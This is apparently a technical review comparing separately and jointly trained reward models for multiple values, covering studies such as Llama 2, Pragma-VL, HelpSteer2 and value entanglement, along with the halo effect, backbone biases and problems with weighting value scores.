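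These results show that per-value training can recover several values in small simulations with exact labels. They don't show that it does this better than joint training, because neither the evaluation nor the appendices compare it with a shared network.

Testing a shared layer in Roadworld would reveal little. Separate networks already score 100% there, so a shared layer could at best match them. It probably would, because a shared layer with three dimensions can represent all three values.

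The firefighting simulation would make a better test. Its two values, professionalism and proximity, both give −1 for evacuating an empty area, fighting a fire that is already out, or ending up incapacitated. A shared network could learn these rules once from both sets of labels. The values disagree on other actions. When a firefighter knows little about the building, gathering information scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity.

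A researcher could give one network two output units, train it on the same comparisons, and repeat the experiment with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 comparisons. If sharing a network helps, it should help most with 100 comparisons. The networks are small, so the experiment would need little computing power.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the method generalizes to real-world data. They also expect training sets to be smaller when human experts have to provide the comparisons.

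### Llama 2's two reward models

The best-known language-model example of separate reward models is Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which used one for helpfulness and another for safety. Touvron and colleagues argued that the task would be harder for a single model, which would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as choose the better response.

They then tested each model on both kinds of comparison. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. In the "clear" pairs, annotators had called one response significantly better than the other.

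| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness, clear pairs | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Safety, clear pairs | 89.9 | 94.3 |

Each model did best on its own value, but the models differ in their training data as well as their parameters. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model's data were about 90% safety and 10% helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues found that the helpfulness data especially helped the safety model on pairs in which both responses were safe.

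The helpfulness model is the closest to a joint model in this comparison. It scored only 1.7 points below the safety model on safety and 7.0 points above it on helpfulness. On the clear safety pairs it was 4.4 points behind, which could matter more in practice because developers most want to avoid mistakes on these pairs.

A fair test would add a third model with one backbone and two heads, trained on all the same comparisons. Without it, we can't tell how much of the safety model's lead comes from having its own parameters and how much from seeing a larger share of safety data.

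### One preference model at several sizes

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained each preference model (their term for a reward model) on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because a helpfulness model learns to prefer answers that do what the user asked, while harmlessness labels often favour a refusal. Models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data learned to handle both. Larger models were more accurate on both, and their accuracy depended less on the proportions of the mixture.

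The below-chance result comes from testing a model on a value it never trained on, so it measures how strongly the two sets of labels disagree. It doesn't show negative transfer, where adding labels for one value hurts performance on the other. In the earlier two-feature example, if the angle between the two values' arrows is 120°, a model trained only on value A ranks 1 − 120/180 = 33% of pairs correctly for value B. A shared model with two dimensions and two heads still ranks every pair correctly for both values.

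The trend with size is more relevant to the choice of design. It agrees with Tanwar and Atanasova's SmolLM2 results, where the mixed model's disadvantage shrank from about 6 points to 1 as the models grew. Both studies suggest that conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is less of a problem for large models than for small ones. But both use a mixed model with one score, so neither measures how much worse a shared model does when each value has its own head.

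### Pragma-VL's single, sequential and parallel heads

*Pragma-VL* gives each value its own head and trains its reward model in two ways. The sequential version freezes the value scores before it learns the overall score, while the parallel version learns all the scores at once. The paper compares both with a reward model that has a single head for overall quality. All three use the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

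The table gives the percentage of validation pairs ranked correctly. The left number in each cell covers pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2, and the right number covers those whose scores differ by at least 4.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | No separate score | No separate score | 79.1 / 81.4 |
| Sequential | 92.6 / 96.5 | 87.9 / 98.2 | 85.5 / 86.8 |
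| Parallel | 94.6 / 98.2 | 92.6 / 98.2 | 96.3 / 98.7 |

The paper attributes the parallel version's lead to "synergistic learning" between the heads, but helpfulness and harmlessness share a backbone in both the sequential and parallel versions. The study has no version with a separate model for each value, so it can't show whether the two values should share a backbone.

In this comparison, letting labels about overall quality change the value scores raised accuracy by 2.0 points on helpfulness and 4.7 points on harmlessness for pairs that differ by at least 2. On the clearest pairs, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on helpfulness but didn't change on harmlessness, so the harmlessness gain came from the less clear pairs.

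Some of this benefit may come from more data, because the comparisons of overall quality affect the value scores only in the parallel version. The overall labels also contain information about the values, because the researchers calculate them as a weighted average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings.

The two versions differ most in the overall score, by 10.8 points on pairs that differ by at least 2 and by 11.9 points on the clearest pairs. The sequential version is at a disadvantage here because it combines its two scores without the question as input.

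That handicap can't explain the single-head model's poor result. Its head uses the backbone's features, so it has access to the question, and it also trains on overall labels with a mixture of comparison and rating losses. Yet it scored 17.2 points below the parallel version. This is a good reason to collect separate ratings for each value, even if the chatbot will only train on the overall score. It isn't evidence for training separate models, because both models in this comparison share their parameters.

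GPT-4o labeled both the training and validation data, so all these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people. The researchers would need two more models, each trained on the ratings for only one value, to test sharing fairly.

### One scorer for seven objectives

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* compares a unified reward model with specialized ones. The seven objectives are accuracy and engagement in mathematics, accuracy and engagement in tutoring, and helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness in general answers. At each step of writing an answer, a chatbot generates five continuations, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot continues from the highest-scoring one.

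The unified model improved all seven objectives compared with an unguided chatbot, but it didn't beat the best specialized model on any of them. In many cases it came close. This looks like evidence for specialized models, but several other things differ:

- The specialist for mathematical accuracy started from a model that other researchers had already trained to check mathematical steps. The unified model started from Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model.
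- The specialists for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness trained on comparisons. For the unified model, the researchers turned the same kind of data into separate labels, with 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every rejected one. A poor response gets a 1 if the alternative was even worse.
- The unified model has one output for all seven objectives, and its training examples are plain dialogues that don't name the objective.

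The last difference is the most serious: nothing in the unified model's input identifies which objective a label refers to. Suppose a step in a mathematical solution is correct but dull, so its accuracy label is 1 and its engagement label is 0. If both labels are equally common for steps like this, the model minimizes its loss by predicting 0.5, which is wrong for both objectives. Extra capacity doesn't help, because the input is the same for both labels. The unified model is therefore a pooled reward model, and the result is better evidence about pooling than about sharing a backbone.

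The most closely matched comparison between the specialist and the unified model is on engagement in mathematics. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B, learned to classify examples as positive or negative, and trained for two epochs with the same batch size and learning rate. The specialist had 11,800 labelled steps, and the unified model had 168,514 examples across all the objectives. Despite the additional data, the unified model did not outperform the specialist. But the missing objective label affects this comparison too, so it can't isolate the effect of sharing parameters.

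Comparing the specialized models with each other also gives a surprising result. The table shows how the chatbot's answers scored when different specialized models guided it. Higher scores are better.

| Reward model guiding the chatbot | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Honesty specialist | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
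| Truthfulness specialist | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |

The honesty specialist produced slightly more truthful answers than the truthfulness specialist. The gap grew when the researchers used a chatbot they had already trained on all three values. Truthfulness was then 0.411 with the honesty specialist, 0.389 with the helpfulness specialist, and 0.363 with the truthfulness specialist. A model trained on a value's own labels may therefore be a worse guide to that value than a model trained for a different one.

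These scores need some caution because the paper also uses trained reward models to grade the answers. A specialist has an advantage over the unified model if the grader is that same specialist or a closely related model. This possible advantage makes the truthfulness specialist's poor score on truthfulness even more surprising.

### Evidence from text models and agents

Some better-controlled comparisons test models that produce text or actions. They are only indirect evidence about reward models, because a model can find a good answer or action without being able to rank the mediocre and bad ones accurately, as a reward model must.

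*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* trains text models directly on comparisons, using three designs. The first trains one output head on all the comparisons pooled together. The second trains a separate model on each value, then averages the models' parameters to make a single model. The third, the paper's own design, gives each value its own output head on a shared backbone.

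| Text model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, one head | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| Trained separately, then averaged | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| Shared backbone, each value's own head | 0.631 | 0.352 | 0.229 |
| Shared backbone, all heads combined | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

The shared backbone with separate heads did best. But averaging parameters can damage models that worked well on their own, and the paper doesn't give results for the separate models before averaging, which would have been the proper comparison for the individual heads. Still, combining all the heads beat each value's own head on that value. Honesty, for instance, rose from 0.352 with the honesty head to 0.369 with all three.

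The same paper includes a small test of how adding objectives to a shared backbone affects performance. With two heads for mathematics, the combined model scored 0.725 on accuracy and 0.873 on engagement. A five-head version that also covered helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness scored 0.725 and 0.859. Adding three unrelated objectives left accuracy unchanged and lowered engagement by 0.014. This is little interference for a 7-billion-parameter model, and it fits the idea that large backbones usually have room for several values.

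*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) directly compares shared and separate backbones. It trains simulated agents from recorded behaviour to earn reward while limiting cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour. The researchers either trained separate agents for reward and cost or gave each objective its own head on a shared backbone, and repeated this with two learning algorithms.

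Sharing a representation sometimes made a large difference. With one algorithm, it raised the reward from −0.78 to 0.89 on the AntVelocity task and from 0.00 to 0.28 on CarGoal1, but only from 0.15 to 0.16 on CarGoal2. The researchers conclude that a shared representation improves results on both objectives.

When the head trained only to earn reward shared a backbone with the cost head, it incurred lower costs than a separate reward agent in 23 of the benchmark's 38 tasks with one algorithm and in 17 with the other. This side effect is welcome in an agent, but a similar effect in a reward model could be a problem because it can be a sign that the scores for different values are entangled. If a helpfulness score rises because an answer is safe, for example, the model may improve a chatbot's behaviour overall while measuring helpfulness less accurately.

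### The evidence side by side

The studies differ most in what they hold fixed, and none of them holds everything fixed except parameter sharing between individual values.

| Study | What was shared | What was held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, firefighting | Nothing between values | Training procedure and network shape; no shared model for comparison | 99.5% on professionalism, 98.7% on proximity |
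| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, Roadworld | Nothing between values | Training procedure and network shape; no shared model for comparison | 100% on all three values |
| Touvron and colleagues | Nothing between the two models, but each trained on some of the other value's data | Test pairs; the training mixtures differed | Each model led on its own value, by 7.0 points on helpfulness and 1.7 on safety |
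| Bai and colleagues | All parameters and the score | Type of model, across several sizes | Larger mixed models did better on both values and depended less on the mixture |
| Tanwar and Atanasova | All parameters and the score in the mixed model | Backbones and seeds | In SmolLM2, the mixed model's deficit fell from about 6 points to 1 as size grew |
| *Pragma-VL* | A backbone in all three versions | Pretrained backbone and validation set; losses and training stages differed | Parallel heads beat sequential ones by 2.0 points on helpfulness and 4.7 on harmlessness |
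| *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, reward models | All parameters and the score in the unified model | Guided-writing procedure; some backbones, losses and label formats differed | The unified model never beat the best specialist |
| *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, text models | A backbone, with one head per value | Starting model and evaluation; separate models appear only after averaging | Separate heads on a shared backbone beat averaged models on all three values |
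| *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* | A backbone, with heads for reward and cost | Tasks and learning algorithms; the models choose actions rather than score them | Sharing raised reward greatly on some tasks and barely on others |

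## What can separate training not fix?

Separate parameters stop one value's labels from changing another value's score. But each model still depends on its own labels and usually on a pretrained backbone, and either may already mix the values. A model can then reproduce its labels well and still measure the wrong thing. Testing it on held-out labels won't reveal the problem if those labels have the same flaw.

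### One impression behind several ratings

The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is the tendency to let an overall impression influence ratings of particular qualities. A rater who likes an answer may rate it higher for both honesty and safety without checking either.

Suppose each rating is the true score for that value plus the rater's impression of the whole answer:

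$$y_{\text{honesty}} = t_{\text{honesty}} + h, \qquad y_{\text{safety}} = t_{\text{safety}} + h$$

Let the two true scores and the impression *h* be independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The ratings then have a correlation of 0.5, although the true scores are uncorrelated. Two separate networks that fit their labels perfectly would each learn the true score plus *h*. That sum has a correlation of 0.71 with the true score, so each network would rank only 75% of pairs correctly by true score. On held-out ratings with the same halo, both would appear 100% accurate.

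More labels wouldn't remove a halo effect that follows something visible in the response, such as length or fluency, because the network can learn it like any other feature. Random noise does average out over many responses, even when it affects several ratings at once. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* models this kind of error by treating each label as a hidden true score plus random noise, and it lets the noise in the overall score correlate with the noise in the attribute scores.

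This happens with images too. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that people comparing AI-generated images rank attractive faces higher, and that the bias carries over into reward models. People showed less bias when asked to rank images by fidelity than by aesthetic preference.

### How closely ratings move together

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely its dataset's ratings for the other four attributes followed the helpfulness ratings. The table compares these results with those for the earlier *HelpSteer* dataset (2023). The last column gives the agreement between raters in HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

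| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

If correctness and helpfulness ratings were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.94 between them would mean that they order 89% of pairs the same way. A developer who trained a separate model on each would get two nearly identical models.

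A halo effect could partly explain the link between helpfulness and correctness scores, since raters scored all five attributes of each response. But wrong answers are also rarely helpful. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all its responses are coherent (the average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4), so good answers differ from bad ones mainly in factual accuracy.

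Less noisy ratings may also have raised the correlation. HelpSteer had one rater per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three and kept the three who agreed most. Averaging several ratings reduces random error, which raises the correlation even if the attributes are no more closely related. The low correlation for verbosity does show that raters didn't give every attribute the same score.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which records people's conversations with 21 language models, shows a similar pattern. Ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness were strongly related, but a high safety rating was only weakly linked to safety being a reason for choosing the response.

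*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these responses. Length, formatting and refusal language predicted people's overall ratings at least as well as text measures designed to match the survey's attributes. Such features could easily contribute to a halo effect. But people who prioritised an attribute also favoured responses from models that other participants considered strong on it. This suggests that attribute ratings contain some attribute-specific information as well as a general impression.

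### Asking about one value at a time

If the halo comes from rating everything together, a developer could ask about each value separately. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, tested this on 50 restaurant reviews and 36 job profiles. Crowdworkers rated coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality, either one criterion per task or all five in one task. The ratings were closer together when workers scored all five at once.

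Ito and Kashima treat separate questions as a partial fix, because someone asked only about coherence may still answer from a general impression of the text or remember rating it on another criterion. Separate rating also cost twice as much, at $0.10 per text (five payments of $0.02) instead of $0.05.

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), raters judged a chatbot's responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first labelled each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for each value. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The more complete answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. A rater asked for a single preference would have to decide which value mattered more.

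For comparison, Dai and colleagues had raters give one overall preference for responses from the same first round.

| Judgement | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 69.00% |
| Harmlessness alone | 66.53% |
| One overall preference | 61.65% |

The researchers also inspected 10% of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

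These results support asking separate questions, but they don't show that the halo effect disappeared. When raters give an overall preference, each decides how much safety counts, so they should agree less even if they all see the same qualities in the responses. Raters who share a halo effect will also agree. And the same person still judged each pair on both values, so an impression formed on one could affect the other.

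Dai and colleagues took their scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset project whose raters, for the first two weeks, judged safety and ranked responses on both values in a single stage. The project's agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, but the raters were also gaining experience, so the change of procedure can't explain the whole increase.

### ArmoRM's verbosity correction

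A developer who can't collect new labels may try to correct the scores afterwards. Wang and colleagues, for example, subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of ArmoRM's other scores to bring the rank correlation with verbosity to zero. This removes the whole association, including any part that wasn't a mistake.

Suppose verbosity is the sum of useful detail *d* and padding *p*, and a third feature *q* captures quality unrelated to length. All three are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Now compare two situations:

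- Length is irrelevant. True helpfulness is *q*, but the model has learned *q* + 0.71(*d* + *p*).
- Detail helps. True helpfulness is *q* + *d*, but the model has learned *q* + *d* + 0.5*p*.

In both, the learned score has a correlation of 0.71 with verbosity. To remove it, the correction subtracts 0.71 times verbosity in the first situation and 0.75 times verbosity in the second. (With normally distributed scores, removing the ordinary correlation also removes the rank correlation.)

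| Situation | Corrected score | Pairs ranked correctly before | Pairs ranked correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length is irrelevant | *q* | 75% | 100% |
| Detail helps | *q* + 0.25*d* − 0.25*p* | 89% | 81% |

When detail helps, the correction removes three quarters of the credit for it and starts penalizing padding, even though padding doesn't affect true helpfulness. The correlation with verbosity was the same in both situations, so the developer couldn't have used it to tell which one applied. To find out, someone has to judge whether longer answers are better, both when they contain useful detail and when they don't.

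The correction also uses the same multiple for a given score on every prompt, even though a proof may need to be long and a question about a date needs only a short answer. A multiple that makes the correlation zero on UltraFeedback can leave a positive or negative correlation on other data, or on one type of question.

The safety score could be wrong in the opposite direction. If the safest answers in the reference data were short refusals, the score would fall with verbosity, and the multiple subtracted from it would be negative. Subtracting it would raise the scores of long answers.

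Helpfulness and verbosity are only weakly correlated in the human ratings of both HelpSteer datasets, but Wang and colleagues describe most of ArmoRM's scores as highly correlated with verbosity. Some of that correlation may therefore come from the GPT-4 ratings in ArmoRM's training data or from its backbone.

### What the backbone brings with it

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Six, including ArmoRM, used backbones from Meta's Llama 3 family, and four used backbones from Google's Gemma 2 family.

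Christian and colleagues gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used it to score single words as answers. There were 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from a psychological dictionary of agency (individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "family"). For each model, they compared the median rank of the two groups.

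Agency words ranked higher as answers to the positive questions in the Llama-based models, and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for answers about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium effect. They also appeared in the ten highest-scoring words, which on average included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

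A second dictionary gave related results. For positive questions, words about authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama backbones, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma backbones. The negative questions didn't always reverse this pattern, so the evidence is clearest for agency and communion.

Christian and colleagues then found that the language models themselves differed before any reward training. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words a higher probability rank than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher than Llama did, in both the chatbot and the original pretrained versions. In all 21 pairings of seven Llama and three Gemma chatbots, "Freedom" leaned towards Llama and "Love" towards Gemma. The gap generally grew with model size, so a larger backbone is unlikely to solve this problem.

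The ten public reward models also differed in their training data and methods, so the researchers trained new pairs of models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B. Both models in a pair had the same comparisons, LoRA adapters and training settings. On Skywork's 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two backbones was widest at the start, narrowed early on, and stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing.

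The gap shrank as the subset of Unified-Feedback used for training grew from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and roughly 100,000 were enough to mitigate it. But that result covers one pair of backbones and two dimensions of value. Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned even more towards communion than Gemma did, still showed a gap after 100,000 comparisons. An existing pair of reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training included an extra loss that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text.

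The study's main limitation is that it scores single words, which are unusual answers. A model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" may not favour freedom when it compares two full responses about a medical problem. The study also measures differences between backbones rather than errors, because there is no correct ranking of "Freedom" and "Love".

None of these experiments tested separate models for individual values, so extending the result to them is an inference. If a developer makes ten copies of one Llama backbone and trains each on a different value, all ten start with the same leaning towards agency. Separate labels can reduce this leaning in each copy, but keeping the parameters separate does not remove it. If it survives in several copies, their scores will share an error even though the copies were trained independently.

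When labels are scarce, separate training could worsen the leaning a reward model inherits from its backbone. Dividing 100,000 comparisons among ten values leaves 10,000 for each model, fewer than in the smallest subset that Christian and colleagues tested. A jointly trained backbone would learn from all 100,000, but that would help only if the other values' labels contain evidence against the inherited leaning. Training on the same value with two different backbones would reveal some of these leanings, but not any that both backbones share.

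### Moral, grammatical and economic good

A backbone may also represent different kinds of "good" too similarly. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. They started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, then wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that grammar varied independently of morality across the 68 sentences. Another set of 68 paired the same actions with an irrelevant object whose price varied, such as a nurse's $25 or $7,500 watch.

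People rated the sentences in the first set for either morality or grammar, with an average of 41 raters per sentence for each. Their morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.05. The correlation was much higher for the models' ratings, at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen2.5 7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no grammatical errors.

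Morality affected Gemma 3 27B's grammar ratings much more than grammar affected its morality ratings. Its grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with people's grammar ratings and 0.40 with their morality ratings. Its morality ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with people's morality ratings and almost none with their grammar ratings, so a developer who checked only the morality ratings would have found nothing wrong.

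Morality also influenced economic ratings in some models. Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with morality but at most 0.30 with the objects' actual prices. The large closed models kept the kinds of value separate, but some smaller closed models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, mixed morality into their economic ratings.

Cho and colleagues also examined the internal activations of several open models. They averaged the activations for morally good sentences and for morally bad ones, and took the difference as a "morality direction". They found grammar and economic directions in the same way. The test sentences' positions along these directions were also correlated, with correlations as high as 0.75 for morality and grammar in Qwen2.5 7B.

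To test whether moral information was interfering with the model's other ratings, they flipped its activations along the morality direction while it rated the sentences. Doing this in the middle layers moved its grammar ratings closer to people's. At the best layer, the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. This is good evidence of interference, but the intervention is a crude fix. Its effect varied between layers, and it could lower the model's agreement with people on morality from 0.92 to 0.68.

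The number of parameters barely predicted how entangled a model's ratings were, so Cho and colleagues doubt that a shortage of internal dimensions is the cause. This entanglement differs from the kind of interference that a wider shared layer can remove. The overlap also appeared in models that had only been pretrained. Cho and colleagues suspect that everyday language is responsible, since people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and purchases.

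The study is limited evidence about reward models because it tested language models on 17 basic actions, without training them on labels for the values being rated. With enough grammar labels, Qwen2.5 7B might have learned to ignore morality when rating grammar. People also didn't rate the second set for economic value, so we don't know whether a kidney donation would have affected some of their answers too.

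A separate model trained on honesty labels likely risks learning a general sense of "good" instead of honesty, though this is again an inference. Suppose nearly all the honest answers in the training data are also safe. If the backbone already has a strong general "good" feature, using it may fit the labels almost as well as learning honesty, which is harder. Training the model separately does not favor the harder solution unless the data include answers that are honest but unsafe, or safe but dishonest.

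### Telling entanglement from real correlation

Two scores can be correlated without being entangled. A chatbot that admits it doesn't know the right dose of a drug is more honest and safer than one that invents a number. If such cases are common, accurate honesty and safety scores should be correlated, and removing that correlation would repeat the mistake of overcorrecting for verbosity.

If each label is a true score *t* plus an error *e*, and the errors are unrelated to the true scores, then

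$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_1, y_2) = \operatorname{Cov}(t_1, t_2) + \operatorname{Cov}(e_1, e_2)$$

The first term on the right is the real relationship between the values, and the second is what a halo adds. We can measure only their sum from the labels, so we can't tell from HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 how much of the link between correctness and helpfulness is real. Cho and colleagues' grammar test is easier to interpret because people's ratings were almost uncorrelated, so nearly all of the correlation in a model's ratings is excess.

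For most pairs of values, the correlation between the models' scores should be compared with a reference other than zero. To estimate that reference, a developer could ask one group of people to rate responses only for honesty and another group to rate the same responses only for safety. If the groups' average ratings have a correlation of 0.6 and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the models are probably mixing the values. A correlation of 0.1 between the models' scores would suggest that a correction had removed a real relationship between the values. The reference is imperfect because polished writing may influence both groups' ratings.

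A closer check is to compare answers that people rate as equally honest. Their honesty scores shouldn't rise with safety. Test pairs that differ in only one value are a more direct way to check this. An honesty model that relies on the usual link between honesty and safety would do well on ordinary answers, but it would score honest, accurate instructions for making a poison too low and a harmless but false compliment too high.

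## What happens when the value scores are weighted and added?

A model can rank every pair of options correctly on each value and still get the totals wrong. In the two-route example, the traveller with weights (2, 1) should take the highway, whose total is −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route. Suppose the efficiency network learns scores that are three times too large:

| Route | Efficiency, tripled | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
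|---|---|---|---|
| City | −5.4 | −2.0 | −12.8 |
| Highway | −6.3 | −1.2 | −13.8 |

The traveller now takes the city route. The model still ranks the city route as more efficient and the highway as more sustainable, so testing each value separately would reveal no mistake. The choice flips whenever the efficiency scores are more than a third too large. Tripling a value's scores has the same effect as tripling its weight, so the traveller's weights are effectively (6, 1).

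Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that weighted totals depend on the units of the value scores. Minutes and litres of fuel have no natural conversion rate, so the weights set one. Saying that efficiency "counts twice as much" therefore has no definite meaning until the units are fixed.

### One scale factor for all values

Proposition 2 in the same paper says when learned scores are safe to add. Let $t_i(x)$ be the true score of option *x* on value *i*, and $l_i(x)$ the learned score. The proposition requires that, for every option and value,

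$$t_i(x) = b\, l_i(x) + K_i$$

The factor *b* must be positive and the same for all values, while each value can have its own offset $K_i$. The true and learned totals then rank the options identically under any weights $w_i$, because

$$\sum_i w_i t_i(x) = b \sum_i w_i l_i(x) + \sum_i w_i K_i$$

The last sum is the same for every option, and multiplying all the totals by a positive number doesn't change their order. In the table above, *b* would have to be 1/3 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, so the condition fails. Tripling both values' scores would not have changed the order of the options.

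The offset must apply to a whole route, not to each stretch of road. If a network scores every stretch 0.1 too high, a route with ten stretches gains 1.0 and a route with five gains only 0.5, which can change how the two routes rank.

Exact graded labels satisfy the condition because, under the assumptions of Proposition 1, *b* equals 1 for every value. Labels based on people's ratings can violate it if the rating scale differs between values.

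The simulations' design also helped keep the scales similar. In the firefighting simulation, the output layer restricts scores to between −1 and 1, which is also the range of the true scores. In Roadworld, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divided each road feature by its total on the most costly route. For a value such as honesty, nobody knows the true range in advance.

### Yes-or-no labels leave the scale open

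This problem affects models with a shared backbone just as much as separate networks. Suppose one backbone has a safety head and an honesty head, both trained on yes-or-no comparisons. If the labels never contradict each other, the gaps between each head's scores keep growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits them, so the two heads can end up on different scales.

If annotators disagree, their labels determine a scale for the scores, but that scale partly measures how much the annotators agree. Suppose 90% of annotators say that answer A is safer than answer B, and 60% say that B is more honest than A. A Bradley–Terry model that fits these shares scores A 2.2 points higher on safety and B 0.41 points higher on honesty. If the scores are added without weights, the safety gap counts more than five times as much as the honesty gap for this pair. The honesty gap may be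 smaller because the answers differ little in honesty, or because honesty is harder to judge.

Joint training doesn't fix this, because each term in its usual loss compares a head's scores only with labels for that head's value. Nothing in the loss compares a safety gap with an honesty gap. That comparison has to come from labels that involve both values, such as an overall preference between a safer answer and a more honest one.

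A developer could divide each value's scores by their standard deviation on a set of reference responses, but the result then depends on that set. If safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 in ordinary conversations and 0.4 in a set full of dangerous requests, the same difference in safety scores counts four times as much when the developer uses the ordinary conversations.

Another option is to learn the weights from overall choices after the value scores are finished, which lets the weights compensate for the scales. With the tripled efficiency scores, weights of (2/3, 1) restore the original totals of −5.6 and −5.4. The model makes the right choices again, but anyone who reads these weights as priorities will wrongly think the traveller cares more about sustainability than efficiency.

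### When different weights explain the same behaviour

Learning weights from behaviour works only if different weights lead to different behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in Roadworld with ten simulated drivers, each with their own weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the scores that would produce it:

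1. Start with some weights and compute the weighted score of each stretch of road.
2. Find the routes that are best under those scores.
3. Count how often these routes use each road and turn, and compare the counts with the driver's.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, then repeat.

In every run, the difference in counts fell to exactly zero. The researchers used each driver's full decision rule instead of a sample of trips, so the errors in the weights can't be due to too little data. The table shows five of the ten drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column is the share of 1,000 random pairs of routes that the learned totals ordered correctly.

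| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.15, 0.41, 0.45) | 95.0% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.54, 0.32, 0.14) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.41, 0.02, 0.57) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) | 98.3% |

The errors mostly move weight between sustainability and efficiency, whose scores rise and fall together. If the two scores were exactly proportional, only their combined weight would affect the choice of route, and driving data could not be used to work out how to divide that weight between them, however much was collected.

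The drivers' choices reveal little about how they weight the values. The driver who gives sustainability no weight and the driver who weights all three values equally have almost identical average scores: −6.80 on sustainability, −8.99 on comfort and −4.82 on efficiency. Once the method matches a driver's road counts, it stops changing the weights, even if they are wrong.

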